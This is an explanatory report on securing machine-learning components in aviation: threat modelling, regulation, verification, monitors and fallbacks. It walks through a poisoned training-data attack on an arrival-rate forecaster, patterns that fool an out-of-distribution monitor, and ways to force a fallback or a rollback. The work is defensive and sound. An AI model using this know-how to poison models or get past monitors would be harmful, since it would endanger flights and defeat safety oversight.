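The following example is invented, but Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists flow management among the concrete uses of AI in aviation. A tool forecasts how many aircraft a large airport can land in each of the next six hours and recommends an arrival rate, which a traffic manager accepts or changes. A commercial supplier sends the tool live weather reports. Once a month the supplier also sends a corrected history of its reports, and the developers retrain the model on the last two years of weather and landing counts.

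The assessment team first decides what is in scope. It includes the supplier's monthly file along with the software and its server, because the file affects the model as much as the developers' code does. The team can't inspect the supplier's network, so it records an assumption that the supplier checks its own corrections. It should then ask for evidence of those checks.

Next it lists the assets and the security properties each one needs. The weather history and the stored model need integrity. The live feed needs integrity and availability, because the tool can't forecast without it. The recommended rate needs integrity until it reaches the manager's screen.

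The attack surface is made up of the interfaces, the points where something enters or leaves. Here they include the live feed, the monthly file, the flight-plan connection, the update server and the supplier's remote-support account. A developer who sometimes receives a corrected file by email is also an interface, though a network diagram probably wouldn't show it.

### Four ways to find threat scenarios

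Teams use several methods to work out what could go wrong at each interface, and none of them is enough alone.

Microsoft's STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (impersonation), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record proves), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team applies the list to every component and data flow in a diagram of the system, which makes it hard to overlook an interface. But STRIDE doesn't rank threats by their effect on flights. The team can also miss a false weather history that arrives from the genuine supplier through the proper channel if its diagram leaves out the supplier's own systems.

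An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into ways of reaching it. Where the attacker can choose between branches, the cheapest one sets the cost. Where several steps are all necessary, their costs add up:

*cost(A or B) = min(cost A, cost B)*

*cost(A and B) = cost A + cost B*

Suppose an intruder needs five days to steal a password at the weather supplier and three more to alter the history, eight in total. Going through the remote-support account would take 12 days plus the same three. If a stronger login raises the password theft to 25 days, the supplier route takes 28 days, but the intruder can switch to the remote-support account and finish in 15. An attack tree shows both routes, so the team can see that the new login alone delays the intruder by only seven days. However, the times are guesses, and the team can only include routes it has thought of.

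STPA-Sec, developed by William Young and Nancy Leveson, starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and the decisions that could cause them. The team asks when it would be harmful to make a decision, not make it, make it at the wrong time or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. For example, it would be harmful to accept more arrivals than the airport can land. The team then works backward to find possible causes of that decision, including intruders, slow data feeds and honest mistakes. The team learns much less about how difficult each attack would be.

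MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with examples from real incidents and tests. A team that knows networks but not machine learning could learn from it that attackers can compromise a model through retraining. However, most of the examples come from outside aviation, so a threat such as a false satellite position may not appear in a useful form. ATLAS also does not show how a wrong forecast would affect traffic.

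### A poisoned weather history

The team chooses one scenario for detailed study. Over two years the airport had 200 hours of low cloud and landed an average of 36 aircraft an hour in them. In clear weather it lands 48. An intruder at the supplier edits the history so that 200 clear hours also appear as low cloud. If the model predicts the average for each condition, its forecast for low cloud becomes

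*(200 × 36 + 200 × 48) / 400 = 42 aircraft an hour*

The intruder has changed 1.1% of the 17,520 hours in the archive. The live feed and the landing counts are genuine, so nobody sees anything odd until the next morning of low cloud.

The tool then recommends 42 arrivals an hour at an airport that can land 36. After three hours, 18 aircraft are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour. Some crews divert to save fuel, and controllers must manage a crowded holding area. They can still keep the aircraft apart, so the team rates the effect as major.

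Some existing checks would help. An experienced manager may remember that 42 arrivals an hour is too many in low cloud, and controllers would ask for a lower rate once the queue grew. But flights already in the air would keep arriving. If controllers noticed the queue after one hour and the lower rate took another hour to have an effect, 12 aircraft would be waiting, the last of them for 20 minutes. The team does not lower its rating for these checks, because low cloud is rare at this airport and a manager who has seen months of good recommendations may accept this one too.

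The team judges how easy the attack would be by the skill, knowledge, access, equipment and time it requires. The intruder needs an account at the supplier and must know that the history feeds the model, but does not need a radio, access to the airport or knowledge of the model's parameters. The team rates the attack as moderately difficult. This organisation accepts a major effect only if the attack would be very difficult, so it needs another security measure.

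The organisation decides to keep its own copy of each live report. Before retraining, a program compares the supplier's history with that copy and sets aside any hourly report that differs until a meteorologist has checked it against the airport's cloud sensor. If the supplier normally corrects 1% of its reports, the meteorologist would check about seven a month, so 200 changes would stand out. An intruder who altered three reports a month would never have more than 72 altered reports in the two-year archive.

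The first version of this measure has a gap when the sensor is out of service. If that is 2% of the time, about 350 hours have no sensor reading, which is more than enough to hide the whole attack. The team closes this gap by keeping the original live report whenever the sensor cannot confirm a correction.

An intruder could still falsify the live report and the history together, but controllers and pilots would see a clear sky despite the report of low cloud. An insider who can edit the organisation's own copy could also get past the comparison. The team now rates the attack as very difficult, and a named manager accepts the remaining risk in writing.

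The team could also reduce the effect of a wrong forecast with a hand-written rule that caps the recommendation at 38 in low cloud. At most six aircraft would then be waiting after three hours, the last of them for ten minutes, even if an ordinary programming error caused the wrong forecast. The airport would lose a few landings on days when it could have handled more. The rule may be the better measure because it works even if the team has misjudged the attackers.

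The organisation should reopen the assessment when a tool gets a new supplier, is used at a second airport or is allowed to set the rate without a manager. It is harder to decide whether retraining should count as such a change. GAO describes an FAA rule that requires a partial assessment of systems every year and a complete one every three years. A tool retrained monthly would go through 36 models between complete assessments, so the organisation has to decide in advance which checks each new model must pass.

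### Why an attack has no failure rate

The team rated how difficult attacks would be instead of estimating how many to expect per year. Engineers can estimate a failure rate for a pump. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years without a pump failure, the fleet has flown 30 million failure-free hours. Under the 3/*n* rule, where *n* is the number of failure-free hours, the failure rate is below one in 10 million hours with 95% confidence. This rate helps predict next year's failures because pumps keep wearing out for the same physical reasons, and usually one at a time.

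Thirty million hours without a successful attack support no such forecast. Someone may publish a working method tomorrow, and every aircraft with the same software then becomes vulnerable on the same day. Attackers also react to new defences, to the chance of a ransom and to wars. The probability of harm has three parts:

*P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(harm, given success)*

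Testers can estimate the chance that a particular kind of attacker will succeed, and a simulator can help estimate the chance of harm. Nobody has the data to estimate the chance that someone will attempt a rare attack. That chance also depends on the other two, since an attack that works easily and does a lot of damage is more tempting.

GAO found that the FAA's process for monitoring aircraft safety problems had received three cyber-related reports, and officials said none involved deliberate interference. This is weak evidence that such interference is rare, because the process covers only events that someone noticed and reported as cyber-related.

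Frequencies are more useful for attacks that happen every day. An airline can use IATA's GPS loss rates to plan for outages, but even these rates doubled between 2021 and 2025 for reasons unrelated to the aircraft.

Some organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) then gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1). Organisations can avoid treating these risks as equal by setting separate acceptance rules for each class of severity.

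### Part-IS and the proposed European AI rules

A European operator of the invented tool is legally required to assess its security risks. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* summarises the two regulations known together as Part-IS, which require an information security management system, a permanent arrangement of people, procedures and records for finding and reducing security risks that could affect safety. According to EASA, one regulation became applicable on 16 October 2025 for organisations such as aircraft manufacturers and airport operators, and the other on 22 February 2026 for airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services, among others. These organisations must also manage risks from contractors and report serious incidents to their authority within 72 hours.

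Part-IS contains no separate requirements for machine-learning components. An operator has to consider poisoned historical weather data if it could affect safety, but the regulations don't explain how to test for poisoning.

EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, would add requirements specific to AI. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the agency's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, and it contains general specifications and suggests ways to meet them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September.

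A second proposal is needed to connect the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but in September AVweb still described it as forthcoming. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* says the agency intends to amend regulations including those for air traffic services, their ground equipment and Part-IS itself. Until EASA makes those amendments, a manufacturer can use the first proposal and EASA's guidance on machine learning as a sign of what the agency will expect, but cannot rely on either as settled law.

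EASA is also still expanding its technical guidance. A draft released in June adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Drone separation agents like those described earlier would need both additions.

The EU AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed aviation rules, and must do so without interfering with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. The amendment postpones the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For most aviation uses, the requirements will apply only when the aviation rules that adopt them take effect.

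The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the terms used to decide whether a system is high-risk. A system intended only to improve performance or efficiency has no safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A supplier could argue that a flow tool exists only to reduce delays. A regulator could respond by citing the assessment of the invented tool, which found that a wrong forecast could clearly reduce safety margins.

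### The draft standard prEN 18282

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks but leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* covers AI-specific cybersecurity and is planned for publication on 12 January 2027. Its process resembles the one for aircraft. A provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines the risks, then chooses measures and tests them.

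The draft divides the problem into data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each. In the invented tool, comparing the two weather histories would detect poisoned data, and the cap of 38 arrivals would control its effect. The testing sections cover what the tester assumes the attacker knows, which would prevent a provider from reporting a test against a weak attacker as if it covered a strong one.

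*prEN 18282* leaves ordinary network security to other standards, so an airline could follow it closely and still lose its model to an attacker with a stolen password. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may substitute another measure but must justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is useful because defences are immature, but someone competent has to read the justification. The draft is for high-risk systems under the AI Act, though providers of other systems can use it too. Whether following it will satisfy an aviation authority depends on rules that EASA hasn't finished.

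### The FAA's 2024 proposal

The United States has no general airworthiness rule on cybersecurity for large aircraft. The FAA instead issues special conditions, which are requirements for features of a particular design that existing regulations don't adequately cover. GAO explains that the manufacturer submits a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and the manufacturer tests the protections on a prototype. If security depends on what the airline does later, the airline must also run a network security programme for the aircraft.

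In August 2024 the FAA proposed to turn this practice into a permanent rule for transport-category aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Applicants would have to identify how an attack could affect the aircraft, judge how severe each effect would be, analyse how likely someone is to exploit the vulnerabilities, and reduce the risk. The FAA argued that common criteria would make certification cheaper and quicker. The rule was still a proposal when GAO reported in July 2026.

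Even a final rule would cover only some of the attacks described in the earlier sections. It concerns "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", which include malware but not physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. A false line painted on a taxiway would probably fall outside it too. An attack on a ground-based planning tool such as SMART would also fall outside it, because the proposal covers only aircraft, engines and propellers.

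### GAO's audit of July 2026

The FAA's Security Authorization Handbook requires an independent assessment of the protections on each of the agency's own systems, and a decision by a responsible official, before the system goes into operation. GAO found that the FAA's written processes matched all the practices GAO had drawn from NIST and industry standards. GAO then checked the records of eight systems, a different sample from the eight in its September report on radio links.

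| Number of systems | State of the security assessment |
|---|---|
| 1 | Current |
| 2 | In operation without an initial authorisation |
| 4 | No annual assessment |
| 1 | No annual assessment or three-year reauthorisation since at least fiscal year 2022 |

Three of the four systems in the third row were high-impact, meaning a compromise could have severe or catastrophic consequences. The eight systems included the wind system at Juneau airport and the FAA's Cybersecurity Test Facility, but not SMART.

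Seven of the eight systems GAO reviewed lacked a current assessment, which shows that the FAA often failed to follow its own process, including for some of its most important systems. This doesn't mean that seven-eighths of all FAA systems lack one, because GAO chose seven of the systems at random within categories and one deliberately, and two came from a list of systems that the FAA considers unsustainable. Even in a simple random sample, finding one current assessment among eight systems would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. A missing assessment also doesn't prove that a system is weak.

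In 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not monitor 62 of 85 air traffic systems in near real time, because of concerns about traffic and safety. By the time of GAO's report, officials said that 20 of the 62 were being monitored, one had been shut down and six were unsuitable for monitoring, leaving 35 others unmonitored.

GAO also examined the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees the security programmes of airports and airlines. TSA's cybersecurity roadmap dated from 2018 and did not identify the offices responsible for carrying it out. GAO made one recommendation to TSA and four to the FAA, and their departments accepted all five. One was that the FAA finish its plan for "zero trust", an approach that checks every user and device at each request for access. The plan did not describe how the FAA would identify data flows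 in two of its four operating environments. An assessor needs to know these flows to list a system's interfaces.

### Cost, overlap and independent testing

Companies have reason to complain about overlapping rules. Of the 11 aviation organisations that GAO interviewed, three had trouble understanding TSA's role. Three others said that TSA's emergency cybersecurity requirements of March 2023 had caused confusion, because companies assumed that such rules were the FAA's job. One airline felt that TSA lacked the resources, authority and expertise to regulate cybersecurity. These 11 organisations don't represent the whole industry, and TSA and Congress have since removed some of the overlap. TSA clarified in 2024 that its requirements exclude anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness, and Congress gave the FAA exclusive authority over the cybersecurity of civil aircraft.

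European companies may have to satisfy Part-IS, general cybersecurity law and eventually the new AI rules. Part-IS reduces some duplication by accepting equivalent work done under the general law. The European Union has acknowledged that late standards and unfinished arrangements for approving systems made the AI Act's compliance burden "heavier than expected".

Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small firm's resources. In a hypothetical example, a repair shop with five employees spends 20 working days a year on its security system, while an airline with 5,000 employees spends 2,000. At 220 working days per employee, that is 1.8% of the shop's labour and about 0.2% of the airline's. This is why requiring the same paperwork from every firm would be a poor use of money.

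Companies can fairly ask regulators to accept one set of evidence for several rules and to demand less from firms whose failures could do little harm, but neither request justifies letting developers be the only testers of an important system. If the developers of the hypothetical tool trusted the supplier's history, they would probably write tests that assumed it was reliable. An outside tester has less reason to assume this and would ask who can edit the file.

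Independent testing on a live air traffic system could interrupt the service. The FAA can reduce this risk by working in its Cybersecurity Test Facility, which it had used for penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts) on 21 high-value systems by September 2024. A copy may differ from the live system, so testers also need to compare the two.

Security assessment results must be able to stop a system from going into service. Two of the eight systems in GAO's sample were operating without an initial authorisation. The FAA had a rule that should have kept them out of service but did not enforce it. More tests would have made little difference in these cases unless someone had, and used, the authority to keep an unassessed system switched off.

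## Testing learned components and monitoring them in service

An assessor who has the authority to keep a system switched off still needs evidence to make that decision. Testers can attack a learned component to look for failures, prove that no input in a defined region breaks a stated rule, or calculate a statistical guarantee. None of these methods covers everything that can go wrong in flight, so operators also need monitors and fallbacks while the component is in use.

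### Testing by attack

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and anyone can confirm it by rerunning the same input, but a search that finds no weaknesses does not prove that there are none. The neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have only five inputs, yet a test grid with 100 values of each would have 10 billion points, and a network could still give bad advice at inputs between them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make the same objection in *Reluplex* to earlier certification work, which relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

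SobolBox illustrates the risk of relying on search alone. The tool samples a network's inputs, looks more closely around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a rule holds if it finds no violation. It gave two wrong answers on 21 test cases in an annual contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

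Defences can also make weak attacks fail without making the model safe. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on disrupting the gradients that attackers use, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 newer defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against attacks adapted to them.

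For a runway detector with a monitor that rejects suspicious images, a sound test plan would include these steps:

1. Write down the claim and the attacker's limits before testing. The claim might be that no painted pattern of up to 100 square metres can move the estimated position by more than 5 metres without an alarm.
2. Give the testers the network, the monitor and its alarm threshold. They should search for inputs that cause a large error and no alarm.
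3. Check the attack software. If it has no limit on how far it can change an image, it should succeed almost every time. If it doesn't, or if random changes work better than calculated ones, the software is probably faulty and its low success rate means nothing.
4. Run the most damaging inputs through the complete control loop, including the aircraft's other sensors, the fallback and the crew.
5. Report every failure, the number of attempts and the computing time.

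The fourth step can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a guidance system measures the aircraft's sideways error once a second and corrects a fifth of it. An attack that shifts the measurement 5 metres, alternately left and right, never moves the aircraft more than 1 metre, because the corrections largely cancel. A steady shift of 2 metres moves it 1.8 metres in ten seconds. A test on single images would rate the first attack as more serious.

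### Proving a rule case by case

Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody would think to test. Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once a solver has fixed which units are active and which output zero, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and a computer can quickly check whether any input violates the property being verified.

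Take a toy network that computes a warning score from the distance *d* to another aircraft, in kilometres:

*score = ReLU(6 − d) − ReLU(2 − d)*

The rule requires a score of at least 3 whenever the other aircraft is within 3 km. Between 0 and 2 km both units are active, and the score is (6 − *d*) − (2 − *d*), which is always 4. Between 2 and 3 km only the first is active, and the score falls from 4 to 3. These two calculations prove the rule for every distance up to 3 km.

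A network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, avoids most of them. It starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU relations, then repairs the broken relations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same unit five times. It also keeps calculating tighter limits on each unit's value. After it had split about 10% of the units, these limits often determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

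The researchers tested ten rules, some on all 45 networks and some on only one. The table gives seven of them.

| Rule | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "no turn" scores better than a set threshold | Held for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| In similar situations, "no turn" is never the worst-ranked advice | Held for 1 network, failed for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "no turn" (two rules) | Both held for all 42 networks tested |
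| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Held for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation and earlier advice of a weak left turn, the advice is "no turn" or a weak left turn | Failed for the one network tested |

Across all ten rules, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time in 5 cases. The 41 proofs of the first rule took more than four and a half days to compute. The developers judged the 35 counterexamples to the second rule acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The counterexample to the last rule was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the developers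 planned to retrain that network.

Reluplex rounds numbers to save time, which could make these proofs wrong. Katz and colleagues check the rounding errors but acknowledge that their checks do not guarantee a correct result.

### How far verification tools scale

The 2026 competition reused the ten ACAS Xu rules and checked the first four on all 45 networks, with 186 cases across all ten rules. Three of the 13 tools settled every case within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the rule in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, but larger networks are harder to verify.

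| Networks | Number of inputs | Cases | Share settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Classifiers for small photographs | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | 3,072 or more | 60 | 63% |

Collins Aerospace supplied the maintenance networks. Some rules limited how much the predicted life may change when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. In 17 of the 62 cases, the tools found counterexamples showing that the network breaks the rule.

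The last two rows understate what the tools can do, because the researchers who proposed these problems favoured hard cases. For the small photographs, they left out cases that a simple method could prove. For the last row, they chose six in ten from tests that had needed more than 100 seconds. On a full set of 60,000 tests of the networks in the last row, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per test, the winning tool ran out of time on only 5%. But the networks had lost accuracy. One classified 57.2% of its images correctly, and the tool could prove for only 35.5% of the images that the classification would stay correct if every brightness value changed by up to 3% of its range.

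Many of these images measure 32 by 32 pixels, whereas a runway image of 1,024 by 1,024 has 1,024 times as many pixels. The competition used 52-by-52 images for its object-detection cases and replaced most of a standard detector with a much smaller network. These results fall far short of a proof about a full-size runway detector.

Neural network verification is a growing field. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list eight teams and 16 main sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, the competition had 11 teams and 24 main sets. α,β-CROWN won both years. The problem sets changed between the two years, so the overall scores don't measure progress.

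Verification tools contain errors too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winning tool failed in one of these ways once in more than 3,000 cases, and the fourth-place tool did so 94 times. A manufacturer that relies on a proof should repeat it with a second, independently written tool. Better still, the tool could write out its proof in a form that a small separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition.

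### False data inside the proven region

Suppose an aircraft is 2 km away but an attacker changes its reported distance to 7 km. The toy network gives a score of 0, which is correct for 7 km, so the crew gets no warning. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the numbers that reach the network, so a separate argument is needed to show that those numbers match the real traffic.

A proof of robustness covers small errors in the inputs. Katz and colleagues examined five situations for one ACAS Xu network. In three of them, the advice stayed the same when every input changed by up to 0.1 on the network's scale. In the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it. Such a proof should not be extended to a false position several kilometres from the true one, because a useful network must give different advice at 2 km and 7 km.

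Proofs about camera-based systems have a similar gap. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns an experimental taxiing controller joined to a second network that generates the camera images. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings, which makes it much easier to verify. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a taxiway with a second painted line if the generator never draws one.

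### Statistical guarantees

Randomised smoothing works on networks that are too large for exact proofs. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the majority answer. Two similar images produce almost the same collection of noisy copies, so the majority cannot change abruptly from one to the other. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far an image can change before the answer might. With two classes, such as "runway" and "no runway", the safe radius is

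*R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)*

Here *σ* is the spread of the noise, *p* is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer, and *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the normal distribution. If *σ* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.99, then *Φ⁻¹(p)* is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58.

The bound *p* comes from sampling. If the network produces the same output for 300 noisy copies of an image, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. At ten images a second, this requires running the network 3,000 times a second. Doubling the radius with the same noise would take about 1.8 million copies of each image.

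The radius measures how much two images differ. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.58, an attacker could change one value by 0.58, or 33 values by 0.1 each. Making a whole runway image 1% brighter, as a thinning cloud might, is a change of about 18, which is 30 times the radius. In the earlier landing example, a sheet 10 metres square covers about 30 by 1.6 pixels from 1 km away. Darkening those pixels by half the brightness range is a change of 6, ten times the radius. The guarantee therefore covers faint digital tampering but neither the cloud nor the sheet. It also doesn't ensure that the classifier's answer is correct, only that the answer stays the same for every image within the radius. If the classifier misses the runway in the original image, it will miss it in those images too.

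Other methods bound how often an attack could succeed. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, study models that predict a range, such as a delay of 10 minutes plus or minus 5. The developer specifies which changes an attacker could make to a record, and the model fails on that record if any of those changes would put the true value outside the range. For a linear model with weights *w*, constant *b* and half-width *γ*, an attacker who can move the inputs *u* by a distance of up to *d* causes a failure whenever

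*|y − w·u − b| + ‖w‖ · d > γ*

where *y* is the true value. The method calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of such failures from the training data, with no separate test set. A developer can also calculate the risk from a stronger attack than the one the model was designed to resist. The basic method assumes that the training records are independent and come from the same source as later ones. Poisoned records would violate this, as would a new runway that changes the traffic.

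### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Once a component is in use, a monitor can check whether each input resembles the training data. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. Ghazanfari and colleagues list two methods for aircraft cameras. One trains the network with deliberately strange images so that it gives less confident answers to them. The other calculates a score from the network's outputs *fᵢ*:

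*familiarity = log Σ exp(fᵢ)*

Suppose a normal image gives an output of 8 for "runway" and 1 for "no runway", for a score of about 8.0. An image unlike anything in the training data might give 1.5 and 1.0, for a score of about 2.0, and a monitor with a threshold of 4 would reject it. But if an attacker's pattern swaps the normal outputs, so that "no runway" gets the 8, the score is again about 8.0. The monitor accepts the image because the score doesn't depend on which answer has the high output.

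Such monitors must also balance false alarms against delay. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of images during a one-minute approach at ten images a second. If a single flagged image raises an alarm, the crew gets about six false alarms per approach. If the monitor waits for three flagged images in a row, and the errors are independent, the crew gets about one false alarm every 1,700 approaches. The wait takes 0.3 seconds, during which the aircraft flies 21 metres. But consecutive images are similar, so errors tend to repeat. If each wrongly flagged image has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the three-image rule still produces nearly one false alarm per approach.

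Published aviation tests seldom report detection delay, false alarms and the effect on the flight together. Habler and Shabtai measured how quickly their ADS-B detector raised an alarm and how often it was wrong, but not how controllers would respond. The 2023 TaxiNet study measured the effect of alarms on the aircraft's path, but only for accidental failures.

Comparing sensors can catch false data that looks normal. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested this at sea with cameras, radar and AIS, which ships use to broadcast their positions much as aircraft use ADS-B. At best, their system reduced the loss from successful patch and spoofing attacks by 100%, but the loss from attacks on several inputs at once by only 35%. The researchers also fooled a basic version of the system by combining false AIS positions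 with radar and camera detections of a small object such as a buoy. An attacker could try the same against aircraft by broadcasting a ghost track at the position of a real drone.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the learned controller's behavior and switches to a simpler controller before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. Engineers can verify the monitor and the simpler controller thoroughly, even if they cannot verify the learned one. ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a standard for this arrangement in unmanned aircraft, F3269. In 2020 Cofer, Amundson and colleagues demonstrated a design based on F3269 for a neural network that taxis an aircraft. The design kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

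The US Air Force has used the same principle in F-16s since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. Its ground collision avoidance system predicts the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map and pulls up at the last moment if the pilot has not. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that automatic takeover can work in service, but it concerns accidents rather than attacks. For example, a false position could make the system compare the flight path with the wrong part of the map.

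The monitor must hand over early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with a heading error of three degrees, and the simple controller only brakes, at 1 metre per second squared. The aircraft travels 5 metres during a one-second delay and another 12.5 metres while braking, and drifts 0.9 metres sideways over that distance. To keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, the monitor must hand over before it is 0.6 metres from the centreline. At 10 metres per second the aircraft would travel 60 metres and drift 3.1 metres, so no handover would be early enough, and the designers would also have to limit the taxiing speed.

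The monitor in this example needs the aircraft's distance from the centreline. If it gets that distance from the same camera as the network, a false marking causes errors in both the monitor and the network.

### Forcing the fallback

An attacker may want to cause the handover, for instance to close a runway by making one aircraft after another abandon its approach. A test plan should therefore count a forced handover as a successful attack, even if the aircraft remains safe.

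Safeguards against rapid switching can help an attacker. Designers often keep a system in fallback for a minimum time so that it doesn't switch rapidly between two controllers. If the minimum is 30 seconds and a one-second burst of interference triggers fallback, an attacker can keep the learned controller switched off by transmitting about 3% of the time.

It is often better to discard only the disputed input. For online services that send data to aircraft, Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend falling back to the last good state. How long that remains safe depends on the data, so each kind needs its own age limit. A list of closed airspace may be usable for an hour, while the last good position of an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second is 4.2 km off after one minute.

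### Human review under time pressure

A person with enough time and an independent source of information can notice a bad recommendation that every automatic check has missed. The designers of TCAS assume that a pilot will begin to respond to the first resolution advisory within five seconds, which leaves no time to investigate whether the intruder is real. Traffic planners have longer, but their time is also limited. For example, two reviewers who each need three minutes per recommendation can together check 40 an hour. If false data causes the software to produce 60, they must rush or leave 20 unchecked.

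The system also needs a safe default for recommendations that nobody has checked. A flow-planning tool can drop them and leave flights on their filed routes. If the tool applied them automatically after a few minutes, an attacker could get a false recommendation accepted by keeping the reviewers busy.

Reviewers become less careful when the software is usually right. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

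An organisation that counts human review as a safeguard should measure how often reviewers catch errors. It could mix 100 false recommendations into ordinary ones in a simulator, at a realistic pace, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 70, the true rejection rate is probably between about 60% and 79%. The result would apply only to the kinds of error in the test. Reviewers who reject a route through a thunderstorm may still accept a detour around a storm that does not exist.

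### Updates and rollback

A proof or test applies to one version of a model, and retraining changes the parameters. For small networks, developers can repeat the proofs and tests after retraining. At 116 seconds per case, checking all 186 ACAS Xu cases takes at most six hours, so developers could do it before every release. They should also rerun every attack that has succeeded.

A new model can first run beside the old one without controlling anything, while engineers compare the outputs. The airline can then install it on a few aircraft. Suppose 20 aircraft make a total of 100 flights a day and a fault appears on one flight in 100. After three days, there is a 95% chance that the fault has appeared at least once. This works for accidental faults, but a backdoor would stay hidden until the attacker used the trigger, and an attacker could wait until the whole fleet had the new version.

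If the new version works incorrectly, the airline needs to be able to restore the previous one quickly. Ghazanfari and colleagues include signed, versioned content and rapid rollback among the protections for electronic flight bags. Engineers should store the previous model together with its scaling values, alarm thresholds and input format, because an old model may give wrong results on data in a new format.

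An attacker can also try to force a rollback. If the old version has a known weakness, the attacker could feed the new one false data until its alarms lead the airline to reinstall the old one. Before approving a rollback, engineers should test the old version against attacks discovered since its release. If neither version passes, they should switch the learned component off and use the simpler controller or manual procedure.
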